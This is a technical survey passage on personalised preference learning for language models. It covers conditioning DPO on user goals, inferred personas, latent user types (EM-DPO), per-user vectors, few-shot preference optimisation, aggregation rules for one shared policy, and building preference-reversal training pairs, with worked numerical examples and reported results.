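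Because Qwen was not shown which response the original annotator had chosen, annotators' mistakes cannot affect the labels. But the labels now depend on Qwen's judgement of what a value implies, and we still don't know which users hold that value. The similarity of two values' descriptions is also a poor predictor of how training on one changes a model's behaviour on the other. Liu and colleagues found that its rank correlation with the effect was only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measures, which used the model's internal activations.

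### Personas inferred from either response

The least direct source is an invented user. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a prompt and two responses, and asked it to describe in one sentence someone who would prefer the first, then someone who would prefer the second. Each pair yields one persona for the chosen response and another for the rejected one, such as a user who likes thorough answers and a user who wants short ones. Large models write these personas well. When GPT-4o had to pick the response that a persona written by Llama 3.1 405B would prefer, it picked the intended one 91% of the time.

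This figure measures whether the persona explains the preference, not whether it describes the person who made the choice. Many personas can explain the same choice. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, someone asks what to eat tonight, and one response suggests pizza, with an exclamation mark, while the other tells them to eat steak. A user might prefer the pizza answer because they like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity. The model also wrote rejected personas almost as accurately as chosen ones, with a gap of 6 percentage points, so its ability to justify a choice is not evidence that anyone made the choice for that reason. Three PhD students who rated 80 personas found both kinds plausible, but thought the rejected ones would apply to fewer people.

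Generating personas takes two model calls per pair. Balepur and colleagues made these calls once, for fewer than 4,000 training pairs, and then trained a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model on the results. They trained only on the chosen personas because the rejected ones helped little.

### When the label contains the choice

The problem with mined beliefs and inferred personas is that they describe a choice someone has already made. Suppose that in the running example we label every user who picked A as welcoming overseas products and every user who picked B as wary of them. The label determines the choice, so the lowest attainable loss is zero, compared with 0.325 given the user's true type. The loss would also be zero in the population where everyone prefers A with probability 0.66 and there are no types, so the label makes ordinary inconsistency look like a difference in goals.

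It also distorts the margins. No finite margin brings the loss to zero, so training would keep pushing the two margins apart, well past the groups' true values of 2.2 and −2.2.

The table shows how often each kind of label predicts a choice between A and B. For the third row, we assume that the user has independently answered the same question before, and predict that they will repeat their answer.

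| Label | Population split 70/30 | Everyone prefers A with probability 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict A) | 66% | 66% |
| True type, known beforehand | 90% | 66% |
| User's earlier choice | 82% | 55% |
| The choice itself | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows the fit a developer sees in training, which is the same whether or not users really differ. The model cannot achieve this fit in deployment, because a new user has not chosen yet. The best substitute may be a label from an earlier choice, which helps in the split population but does worse than no label in the other. No label obtained beforehand can exceed 90% in this example, because users themselves deviate one time in ten. A fit higher than users' own consistency allows is therefore a sign of leakage.

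A persona written from a test pair can reveal what the response should look like, so Balepur and colleagues also ran their tests with personas borrowed from the most similar training prompt. They compared their model with DPO without personas on a scale that combines personalisation and quality, where 0 means no advantage and 100 means winning every decided comparison. On the Anthropic dialogues, the advantage fell from 23.0 with personas from the test pairs to 8.4 with borrowed ones. On BeaverTails, a set of questions on sensitive topics, it fell only from 41.6 to 36.8. Borrowed personas may also suit the new prompt less well, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

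A model can still learn how to act on a goal from a label inferred from the annotator's choice. To act on a request for short answers, it has to learn what a user who wants them would like, whether or not the original annotator wanted brevity. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, eight students wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the responses. The model trained on inferred personas adapted to the students' personas clearly better than plain DPO on BeaverTails, and slightly better on the Anthropic dialogues. But we can't conclude from such labels that the goal was the reason for the choice, or that it will predict the next one.

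A-IPO avoids this problem because its classifier infers intent from the prompt, not from the choice. Methods that infer a hidden user type from choices can avoid it only by using separate sets of choices for inference and prediction.

### Predicting held-out choices

To check for leakage, the developer should fix $z$ first and then predict choices that were not used to produce it. The goal may come from a survey or from earlier conversations. The developer should hold out whole conversations, since responses to the same prompt could otherwise end up in both training and test data. For each held-out pair, the sign of $M_\theta(z)$ gives the conditioned model's prediction, and the developer can compare the share of correct signs with a pooled model's. Swapping goals between users at random also helps, because if the model predicts just as well with another user's goal, the user's own goal is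 not improving the predictions.

Chen and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 1,309 PRISM participants, using statistical models of the scores instead of DPO. Their pooled model used features of the responses, such as length and relevance to the prompt, but no information about the person. It ordered 65.8% of held-out response pairs correctly. They then added one source of personal information at a time.

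| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Importance ratings, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Importance ratings, combined with other participants' views of each model | +0.02 |
| Similarity to the participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Reasons the participant gave for other choices | −0.17 |
| Feedback the participant wrote on other conversations | +0.13 |
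| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Only the written feedback produced a gain whose 95% interval lay above zero (0.02 to 0.24), but Chen and colleagues did not correct these intervals for the number of comparisons. The changes were also small when they used only conversations from before the held-out one. Improving the model for everybody helped about eight times as much as the best personal information.

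Participants' reasons for past choices show why a good fit can mislead. The reasons they gave after each choice closely tracked how well they thought the chosen response had performed on the quality in question, but the same kind of reasons from other conversations did not help predict the next choice.

These results are discouraging for conditioning on stated goals, but not conclusive. Chen and colleagues compared the written wishes with responses using a small sentence-embedding model, and a language model that reads the wishes as instructions might get more information from them. The participants also differed in lasting ways. For example, the weight they gave to length had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. But half a dozen conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost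 uncorrelated. Individual weights made the predicted scores more accurate but didn't improve the predicted order of the responses, which is all that DPO uses.

The type of question also matters, because conditioning can change the predicted order of two responses only where users with different goals disagree about that order. In the running example, every pair concerns an issue on which the two groups want opposite things, so knowing the user's type raises accuracy from 66% to 90%. PRISM's conversations cover many topics, and its 2023 models differed widely, so many of its pairs probably contain a response that most people would prefer.

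*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study by Chen and colleagues, brought back 530 of the participants two years later. It supports the same conclusion, reporting that fine-tuning on an individual's own preferences gave only marginal gains over fine-tuning on everyone's.

### The gap between stated goals and choices

Kirk and colleagues had already noticed that the importance ratings correlated only weakly with the ratings participants gave after their conversations. They suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may be responsible. The reanalysis by Chen and colleagues narrows down the possible causes.

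One reason is that people reward things the survey didn't ask about. None of the importance ratings concerned length, but of the features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher out of 100, even though Kirk and colleagues had instructed the models to stay under 50 words.

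The size of the gap also depends on how one measures the stated quality. Chen and colleagues first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a stand-in for safety. Participants who gave a quality high priority did not reward the matching feature any more than others did, but they did give higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. The effect was specific to the quality in question, but at under one point per standard deviation of priority, it was small next to the effect of length. People's statements were therefore informative, but they described qualities as readers perceive them, which simple features of the text don't capture well.

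More concrete statements matched behaviour more closely. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their feedback gave length less weight in their scores, and this held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. The relative priorities from the survey did not predict that weight. A direct question about length would probably yield a more useful $z$ than a slider for helpfulness, but nobody has tested this on held-out choices in PRISM.

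People also mention different things when they speak in general and when they explain a particular choice. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in PRISM's survey texts and in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of the PRISM texts and 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and words about fairness in 11.5% and 0.7%. Words about directness were more common in the HelpSteer2 reasons (14.2%) than in the PRISM texts (8.3%). These differences are not only between general statements and explanations of actual choices, because the two datasets also asked different people different questions.

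*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. In its experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Two of the earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

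The difficulty was mostly that people find it hard to put their goals into words. When an AI wrote the instructions under the same conditions, an agent that followed them predicted about as well as one that had seen all 13 choices. Stated goals can therefore carry as much information as choices, at least for a task this simple. The results also varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for about half of them and written instructions for a quarter, while the rest saw no difference. When participants had to decide which of the two agents should act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

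## Inferring what users want from their choices alone

Some preference datasets contain no stated goals but record which choices came from the same user. Someone who has repeatedly preferred answers wary of foreign trade will probably prefer such an answer again, so a user's earlier choices can take the place of a stated goal. A method can use these choices to sort users into types, turn each user's choices into a vector, or put them in the prompt unchanged. How well this works depends on how many choices each user has made and whether each choice was between two responses or among more.

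### Sorting users into types

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that every user belongs to one of $K$ hidden types, each with its own reward. If we knew everyone's type, we could train a policy for each type with ordinary DPO. If we had those policies, we could infer a user's type from how well each policy predicts the user's choices. At the start we have neither, so their method, EM-DPO, alternates between the two tasks. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm for data with hidden categories:

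1. Make $K$ copies of the reference model, one for each type, and assume that each type makes up a share $\eta_k = 1/K$ of the users.
2. For each user $i$, compute the probability of each type given the user's choices. If $p_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability of the user's choice $j$ under policy $k$, which is $\sigma$ of that policy's reward margin, this is
$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_j p_\ell(c_{ij})}.$$
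3. Train each policy with DPO on everyone's pairs, multiplying the loss on user $i$'s pairs by $\gamma_{i,k}$. Set $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over all users.
4. Return to step 2 with the new policies and shares.

If the policies in the 70/30 example already have the right margins of 2.2 and −2.2, a user who has chosen A once belongs to the majority with probability 0.95. A user who has chosen B once belongs to the minority with probability 0.79, so this user's pair has a weight of 0.79 in training the minority's policy and 0.21 in training the majority's. A second choice of B raises the probability of belonging to the minority to 0.97. One choice of each kind leaves it at 0.30, the minority's share of the population.

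As long as the policies are identical, they predict every choice equally well, so every user has the same weights and each policy gets the same training as in pooled DPO. To make the policies differ, Chidambaram and colleagues first group the users with K-means, a simple clustering algorithm. They warn that EM is sensitive to the starting point and may settle on a poor solution. The developer also has to choose $K$. Chidambaram and colleagues used validation data and arrived at four for both of their datasets, although they had built one of them from three types.

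### What pairwise choices leave open

When each user has made only one choice between two responses, data from more users may not help us infer what they want. Two populations illustrate this. The first is the one in the 70/30 example with the third response C, where the majority ranks the responses A, B, C and the minority ranks them in reverse. In the second, 40% of users share that majority's preferences and the other 60% are indifferent. For choices among three responses, we use the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$.

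| Choice | 70% prefer A, 30% the reverse | 40% prefer A, 60% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 66% | 66% |
| A over C | 70% | 70% |
| A out of all three | 63% | 56% |
| B out of all three | 10% | 24% |
| C out of all three | 27% | 20% |

The pairwise rates are the same because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$. Two users with exactly opposite preferences choose A over B half the time on average, as two indifferent users would. So the 30% minority and an equal number from the majority together produce the same pairwise rates as if all of them were indifferent. With all three responses on offer, the opposed users rarely pick B, which is the middle option for both groups, whereas indifferent users pick it a third of the time. The difference matters to a developer because always giving A fails 30% of users in the population with opposed preferences and nobody in the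 one with indifferent users.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove the negative result with a similar case, in which half the users have the opposite preferences to the other half. For the positive result, they use a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. By this theorem, if each of infinitely many users names a favourite among three or more responses, the data determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough across the responses, and that extreme weights are not too common. It also assumes that users' preferences do not influence which prompts and responses they see. This last assumption fails when people write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM.

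The abstract extends the negative result to any finite number of binary choices per user, but the proof covers only one choice per user. Two choices are enough to distinguish the populations in the table, because a user's two answers about A and B would agree 82% of the time in the first population and 63% in the second. A developer could estimate a user's reward directly from many varied binary choices by that user, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward.

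Chidambaram and colleagues tested the result on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between short self-descriptions such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how accurately the trained policies predicted new choices.

| Training method | Opposed type 1 | Opposed type 2 | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
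| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the true types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Letting users choose among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below what DPO achieved with the true types and plenty of data. The theorem concerns what can be inferred from the choices of infinitely many users, and EM-DPO can infer much less from a finite number.

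In a second test, each simulated user answered 32 survey questions according to the distribution of opinion in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for pooled DPO and 74.0% for DPO with the true countries. Knowing the country therefore helped little in this dataset, and no method could have shown much advantage. EM-DPO did produce larger reward margins than DPO with the true countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that it found structure within countries. But a larger margin can also overstate how strongly users prefer a response. They also used the evaluation data to pick the best EM-DPO policy for each country, whereas pooled DPO produced only one policy.

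Developers may not need new annotation to get choices among three answers, because PRISM's scores already rank up to four answers to the same message. A developer who splits these rankings into anonymous pairs loses the information that separates the populations in the table.

### A vector for each user

Preferences may vary continuously, in which case any fixed set of types is an approximation. Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, instead uses a vector as $z$. An encoder network reads several of a user's choices and outputs a normal distribution over vectors. The reward model scores responses using a vector drawn from this distribution. Training raises the probability of the user's choices while penalising distributions that differ from a standard normal. The spread of the distribution measures the remaining uncertainty about the user, which can help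 a developer decide which question to ask next. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which the encoder reads earlier pairs and the reward model predicts others, which avoids leakage.

The reward model may learn to ignore the vector. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this with simulated users who each valued one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. With Llama-3.2-3B, VPL predicted 57.0% of choices correctly and an ordinary single reward predicted 57.1%. The encoder gave every user nearly the same vector. With only two qualities, the vectors did differ between users, but VPL was still about as accurate as the single reward (62.4% and 62.3%), so variation in the vectors does not prove they are useful.

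Kim and Kim's remedy uses fictitious users whose choices are all reversed. Reversing a user's choices also reversed the sign of the average vector when VPL worked, on a simple dataset about pets, but left the vector unchanged when VPL failed. They added a training term that encourages the reversal and changed how the vector enters the reward model. Accuracy with four qualities rose to 61.6%, and computing time increased by about 2%.

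### Earlier choices in the prompt

A language model can also take a user's earlier choices directly as input. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put up to eight of these choices into the prompt, each with its question and both responses, followed by a new question. Training raises the probability of the user's preferred response to the new question relative to the one they rejected. Training repeats this for many users, so the model learns to infer preferences from a few choices, which it can then do for someone new.

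In the 70/30 example, a user who picked A once will pick it again on the same question with probability 0.86, and a user who picked B once will pick A the next time with probability 0.26. A model that sees only that one earlier choice should therefore learn margins of 1.85 and −1.02. These are closer to zero than the groups' own margins of 2.2 and −2.2 because one choice leaves some doubt about which group the user belongs to.

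FSPO mostly uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target so that the difference does not keep growing. Optionally, the model writes a description of the user from their earlier choices before it answers. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on more than a million synthetic preferences from personas written by language models. Where a persona did not settle which of two responses the user would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a reason for the choice to the persona. This made the personas' choices very consistent, reducing the uncertainty in a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. Real people's preferences may be harder to infer from eight choices.

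The main result is an average win rate of 87% over three tasks against an unpersonalised model, with GPT-4o judging which response suited the persona better. The tasks were writing reviews, explaining things at a given level of education, and answering general questions for 1,500 personas. Singh and colleagues report more baselines for the third task. All the win rates in the table are against the original Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had no information about the user.

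| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, earlier choices in the prompt | 62.8% |
| Original model, earlier choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled IPO, no earlier choices | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a predicted description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9% |

Much of the gain over the original model comes from pooled preference training. FSPO adds about 10 points to that gain, or 18 with the predicted description. Its win rate also depends on the number of earlier choices. With four, it was 72.1%, no better than pooled IPO's.

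In the test with real people, 50 participants recruited online first chose between pairs of responses, then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time and to a supervised fine-tuned model's 72.3% of the time, which Singh and colleagues summarise as 70%. Neither baseline had pooled preference training, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from personalisation. The questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel. Singh and colleagues deliberately avoided political and moral questions, on which users' values are most likely to conflict.

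Singh and colleagues did run FSPO on PRISM, which contains many such questions. It predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is hard to reconcile with the reanalysis by Chen and colleagues, in which the best personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 points. A language model that reads whole responses may well find patterns that the statistical models in the reanalysis missed. But Singh and colleagues describe the PRISM test only briefly and do not say whether they held out whole conversations, so leakage may explain part of the result.

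### One policy for everybody

Sometimes a single policy has to serve all users, for instance because the developer cannot tell them apart. Shirali and colleagues look for a rule to guide such a policy by combining the types' rewards into one score for each response. The rule must rank the responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. This excludes maximising the reward of the worst-off type, which depends on offsets in the types' rewards that the choices do not determine. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards meets the requirement. If everyone counts equally, this is the average reward.

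In the 70/30 example, A's average advantage is $0.7 \times 2.2 - 0.3 \times 2.2 = 0.88$, but pooled DPO learns a margin of 0.66. DPO averages the choice probabilities and then converts the result into a margin. Because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, this gives strong preferences less weight. Correcting the error would not help the minority here, because both groups care equally about the outcome and the majority is larger. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an indifferent reference model, a margin of 0.88 implies odds of about 6,600 to 1 in favour of A, compared with 760 to 1 for pooled DPO.

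Maximising the average reward does protect a minority that has more at stake. In the earlier example of a response that 90% of users slightly favour and 10% find deeply offensive, the average advantage of the offensive response is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 10.5 = -0.6$. A policy that maximised the average reward would produce it about 0.25% of the time, whereas pooled DPO would produce it 92% of the time.

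Chidambaram and colleagues aim to protect small groups, however much or little they have at stake. They define a type's regret as the reward it loses when the shared policy replaces the policy trained for that type, and they minimise the largest regret across types. Regret is the difference between two rewards for the same type of user, so the unknown offset cancels. In the 70/30 example, the solution is to give A and B equally often, regardless of the groups' sizes. Each group then loses about 1.1.

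The procedure starts from the reference model and gives every type the same weight. It trains the shared policy briefly with DPO on all users' pairs, weighting each pair by the user's type probabilities and the types' current weights. It then measures each type's regret, raises the weights of those with the largest regrets, and repeats. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the types' policies at random. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 and 6.26. These figures measure regret for the types that EM-DPO inferred. If those types are wrong, as many must have been in the personality data, the real groups may still be poorly served even when every inferred type has a small regret.

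Finding the policy with the highest average reward requires some information about who made which choice. The 56% of choices that favour the offensive response could also come from users who all slightly prefer it, and it would then have the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that anonymous pairs are not enough to identify the policy with the highest average reward.

Two labels from the same person already allow an improvement. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average reward gap between two responses and $V$ for its variance across users. The share of users who prefer the first response is then approximately

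$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues estimate $V$ from how often two choices by the same person go together, then train with both terms. In a small simulation, this moved the policy from compromise responses towards those with the highest average reward. The two-term formula is an approximation, and it can overcorrect when groups are far apart. In the 70/30 example, where the true average gap is 0.88, 66% of users choose A. The first term alone predicts 71%, and the two terms together predict 53%.

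With a label from every type on every pair, a loss can find the right policy exactly, given enough data. Suppose that one user of each type compares the same two responses, and keep the pair only if they all agree. The odds that they agree on the first response rather than the second are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$. The exponent is the number of types times the average gap, which is what the policy should learn. DPO on the unanimous pairs, with the margin multiplied by the number of types, therefore converges to the policy with the highest average reward.

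The drawback is that little data remains. To represent the 70/30 population, seven users from the majority and three from the minority would have to label each pair, and all ten would agree on only about one pair in 2,100. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss computed directly from the policy that reliably finds the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Roughly, this is because a single policy represents only the average gap, while the probability of a split vote also depends on how the individual gaps differ. Two populations with the same average gap can produce different split votes, so a loss that used these votes could lead to different policies even though the right policy is the same for both.

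The unanimous-pairs loss was tested on Llama-3-8B with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The policy's ranking agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4% for DPO. The three types' choices for each training pair were redrawn until all agreed, so the comparison does not account for the discarded labels. Separate reward models did much better, at 89.6% with ordinary training and 93.9% with the unanimous labels.

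Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method that uses all the data. The developer trains a reward model for each type, averages the models' scores, relabels the preference pairs with the average and then runs ordinary DPO. This requires extra training and storage for every type, and enough choices from each type to learn its reward.

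## Building training pairs that make the model use the goal

A model may learn to ignore the goal if it can predict most of the preferred responses without it. To make the model use the goal, a developer needs preference reversals, in which the same two responses rank in opposite order under different goals.

### How little a goal helps on ordinary data

Suppose that the majority and the minority want opposite things on only 5% of the questions in a dataset, as they do on the one about overseas products. On the other 95%, both groups prefer the same response with probability 0.9. Knowing a user's type lowers the loss by 0.316 nats on the contested questions and doesn't change it on the rest, so the average reduction is 0.016 nats per pair. Accuracy rises only from 88.8% to 90%. A model could easily gain as much by learning slightly more about what makes any response clear or complete.

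Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that Preference Bench is a dataset of this kind. It gives a written criterion for each of its 1,998 comparisons. Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter judge model trained on similar data, picked the labelled winner 95.1% of the time with the criterion and 95.0% without it. The researchers then replaced the criteria with an instruction to rate the responses at random. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the original labels half the time, but Prometheus-2 agreed with 87.6% of them.

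### One reversal worked by hand

Someone asks whether to use their spare income to pay off a mortgage early. Response A recommends doing so and explains how overpayments shorten the loan. Response B recommends investing in shares instead and explains that they may earn more than the mortgage costs but can also fall in value. Both are competent, and the better one depends on what the user wants.

| Goal | Chosen | Rejected |
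|---|---|---|
| $z_1$: "I want to owe nothing by the time I retire." | A | B |
| $z_2$: "I want to build the most wealth over thirty years and can accept losses on the way." | B | A |

Write $M(z)$ for the margin in favour of A under goal $z$. The loss on the two preference pairs is

$$-\log \sigma(M(z_1)) - \log \sigma(-M(z_2)).$$

If the model ignores the goal, the two margins are equal, and the loss is lowest when both are zero. The loss is then 0.693 nats per pair, the same as for a coin toss. The model can do better only by using $z$, however well it can tell good financial advice from bad.

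DPO starts with the trained model equal to the reference model, so both margins begin at zero. The gradient of the loss at that point is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\big(M(z_1) - M(z_2)\big),$$

so the first update widens the gap between the margins. Any change that would favour A equally under both goals cancels out.

The wording of the goals matters too. If $z_1$ were "I want to pay off my mortgage early", the model could pick the winning response by matching its words to the goal. It would learn little about what to recommend to someone who only says they dislike debt.

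### Reversals written by a language model

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of such reversals, called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), mostly with GPT-4 Turbo. They started from about 42,000 prompts that have no single correct answer. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4 Turbo six categories from a list of 40, such as humour or economic feasibility, and asked it to write two specific criteria from different categories. The instructions asked for independent criteria rather than direct opposites. The model then wrote two good responses, each meant to be better under a different criterion. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for nutritional facts and history, and the other for the effect on the food industry.

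In a second prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to check each example against five requirements and reject it if any was in doubt. For every criterion that passed, the model wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it. After another round of checks, 10,167 reversals remained for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97% of the examples based on criteria and 95% of those based on scenarios.

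Without the context, every model they tested scored close to 50% on these reversals, as intended. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral-based reward model on different datasets. All the accuracies in the table are for rankings made with the context.

| Further training | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| 40,000 examples in the style of Preference Bench | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% |
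| About 34,000 examples, 60% of them from RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

The first two columns favour RPR training because its training examples came from the same process as the test examples. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test. It comes from another group and pairs responses to the same question written under different system prompts. On this benchmark, training with reversals raised accuracy by 11 points, while training on criteria that rarely change the winner lowered it by 4. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so reversals may not account for the whole difference.

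Pitis and colleagues trained on only one randomly chosen side of each reversal within each format. The two sides therefore didn't cancel exactly, unlike in the worked example, but because the choice was random, no general feature of the responses could predict the winner. The researchers trained a separate reward model instead of using DPO, but the argument about the loss applies to both methods because both fit a reward margin.

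### Errors in inferring and in applying the goal

A model that uses the goal can still fail if it receives the wrong one. Pitis and colleagues separate this error from mistakes in applying the right goal. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward gap between two responses under the user's actual goal $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the gap the model predicts for that goal. If the model receives an inferred goal $\hat c$ instead, its prediction is $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$. Adding and subtracting $\hat\Delta_c$ gives

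$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the correct goal. The second is the change in its prediction when the inferred goal replaces the correct one.

In the 70/30 example, a minority user's true gap in favour of A is −2.2. Suppose a conditioned model predicts −1.8 for the minority and 1.8 for the majority. Its error for this user is 0.4 with the right goal and 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.0 with the wrong one, where the second term is the change in prediction caused by the wrong goal. Pooled DPO predicts 0.66 whatever the goal, so its second term is always zero, but its error for this user is 2.86. Training on reversals therefore reduces the first term but increases the error that a wrong goal adds.

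When a prompt is compatible with several goals, Pitis and colleagues take the average gap as the target, and the bound becomes

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|.$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of each goal given the prompt, and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate. The second sum weights each error in $\hat p$ by the size of the predicted gap, so misjudging a goal's probability does little harm if the goal hardly affects the choice.

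The bound doesn't determine how detailed a goal should be. If $z$ is "The preferred response is A", applying it is trivial, but inferring it is as hard as deciding what to write. If $z$ is empty, there is nothing to infer and the whole error falls in the first term. Pitis and colleagues expect a gradual trade-off between these extremes. In their tests, accuracy fell from 98.5% with specific criteria to 96.2% with scenarios and 80.3% with five general user profiles, each applied to every prompt. Noisy labels probably explain part of the last drop, since GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels for the profiles but matched only 73.8% of its own labels when it scored each response separately.

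### Reversals from quality scores

Many preference datasets already contain a quality score for each response, and a developer can turn these scores into reversals without writing any new text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, use a target score $g$ as the goal variable. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, its reward under the target is

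$$R(x,y,g) = -(g - r(x,y))^2.$$

If two responses score 9 and 8, a target of 9 gives them rewards of 0 and −1, so the first wins, while a target of 8 gives them −1 and 0, so the second wins. This turns one pair into two with opposite winners. The system prompt tells the model to generate responses with the target score, and training then uses ordinary DPO. When the model is in use, the target is always the highest score, such as 10.

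Zhang and colleagues used relabelling to address a weakness of ordinary DPO, which lowers the probability of a rejected response even if it is almost as good as the chosen one. After relabelling, the same response is also the chosen one when its own score is the goal. On held-out data, the probability of rejected responses with scores above 5 fell much less than under ordinary DPO.

They applied the method to UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rates adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses.

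| Training | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 24.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
| DPO, half the data relabelled | 29.6 | 26.9 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| DPO, all the data relabelled | 31.2 | 30.1 | 59.3 | 43.9 |

Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, so the third row uses only half of the original data to match the number of pairs in ordinary DPO. It still does better than ordinary DPO in every column, so the larger dataset cannot explain the whole gain.

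Reversals don't explain all of the improvement either. In another test, with Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues added the chosen response's score to each pair but left out the reversed copy. With scores from a small reward model, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 41.8% to 44.7%, while the full method raised it to 48.2%. With scores from a stronger reward model, the version without reversals raised the win rate from 42.3% to 48.7%.

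On the main benchmarks, the model is also tested only with the top score as its target. A model that had become better overall but ignored the target score would do just as well, so these results are little evidence of whether the model can follow different targets.

### Reversals from conflicting image qualities

Scoring each response on several qualities gives more meaningful reversals. One image may be more beautiful while another fits the prompt better, and people could reasonably choose either. Jang and colleagues use such conflicts in MCDPO (multi-reward conditional DPO), the method they used to train their conditioned image model. The condition records a win, loss or tie on each of five criteria. One is the original human choice. The other four come from scoring models, one for aesthetic quality, one for fit to the prompt and two for general quality.

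Each pair enters the loss twice. If the first image wins on beauty and loses on fit to the prompt, the model learns to prefer it under the condition "win, lose" and to prefer the second image under "lose, win". During training, the method randomly replaces some entries in the condition with ties so that the model does not neglect a hard criterion in favour of an easy one. Without this step, the win rate for aesthetics rose from about 92% to 96%, but the rate for fit to the prompt fell from about 58% to 49%. A model conditioned on users' goals could likewise use one part of a goal and neglect another.

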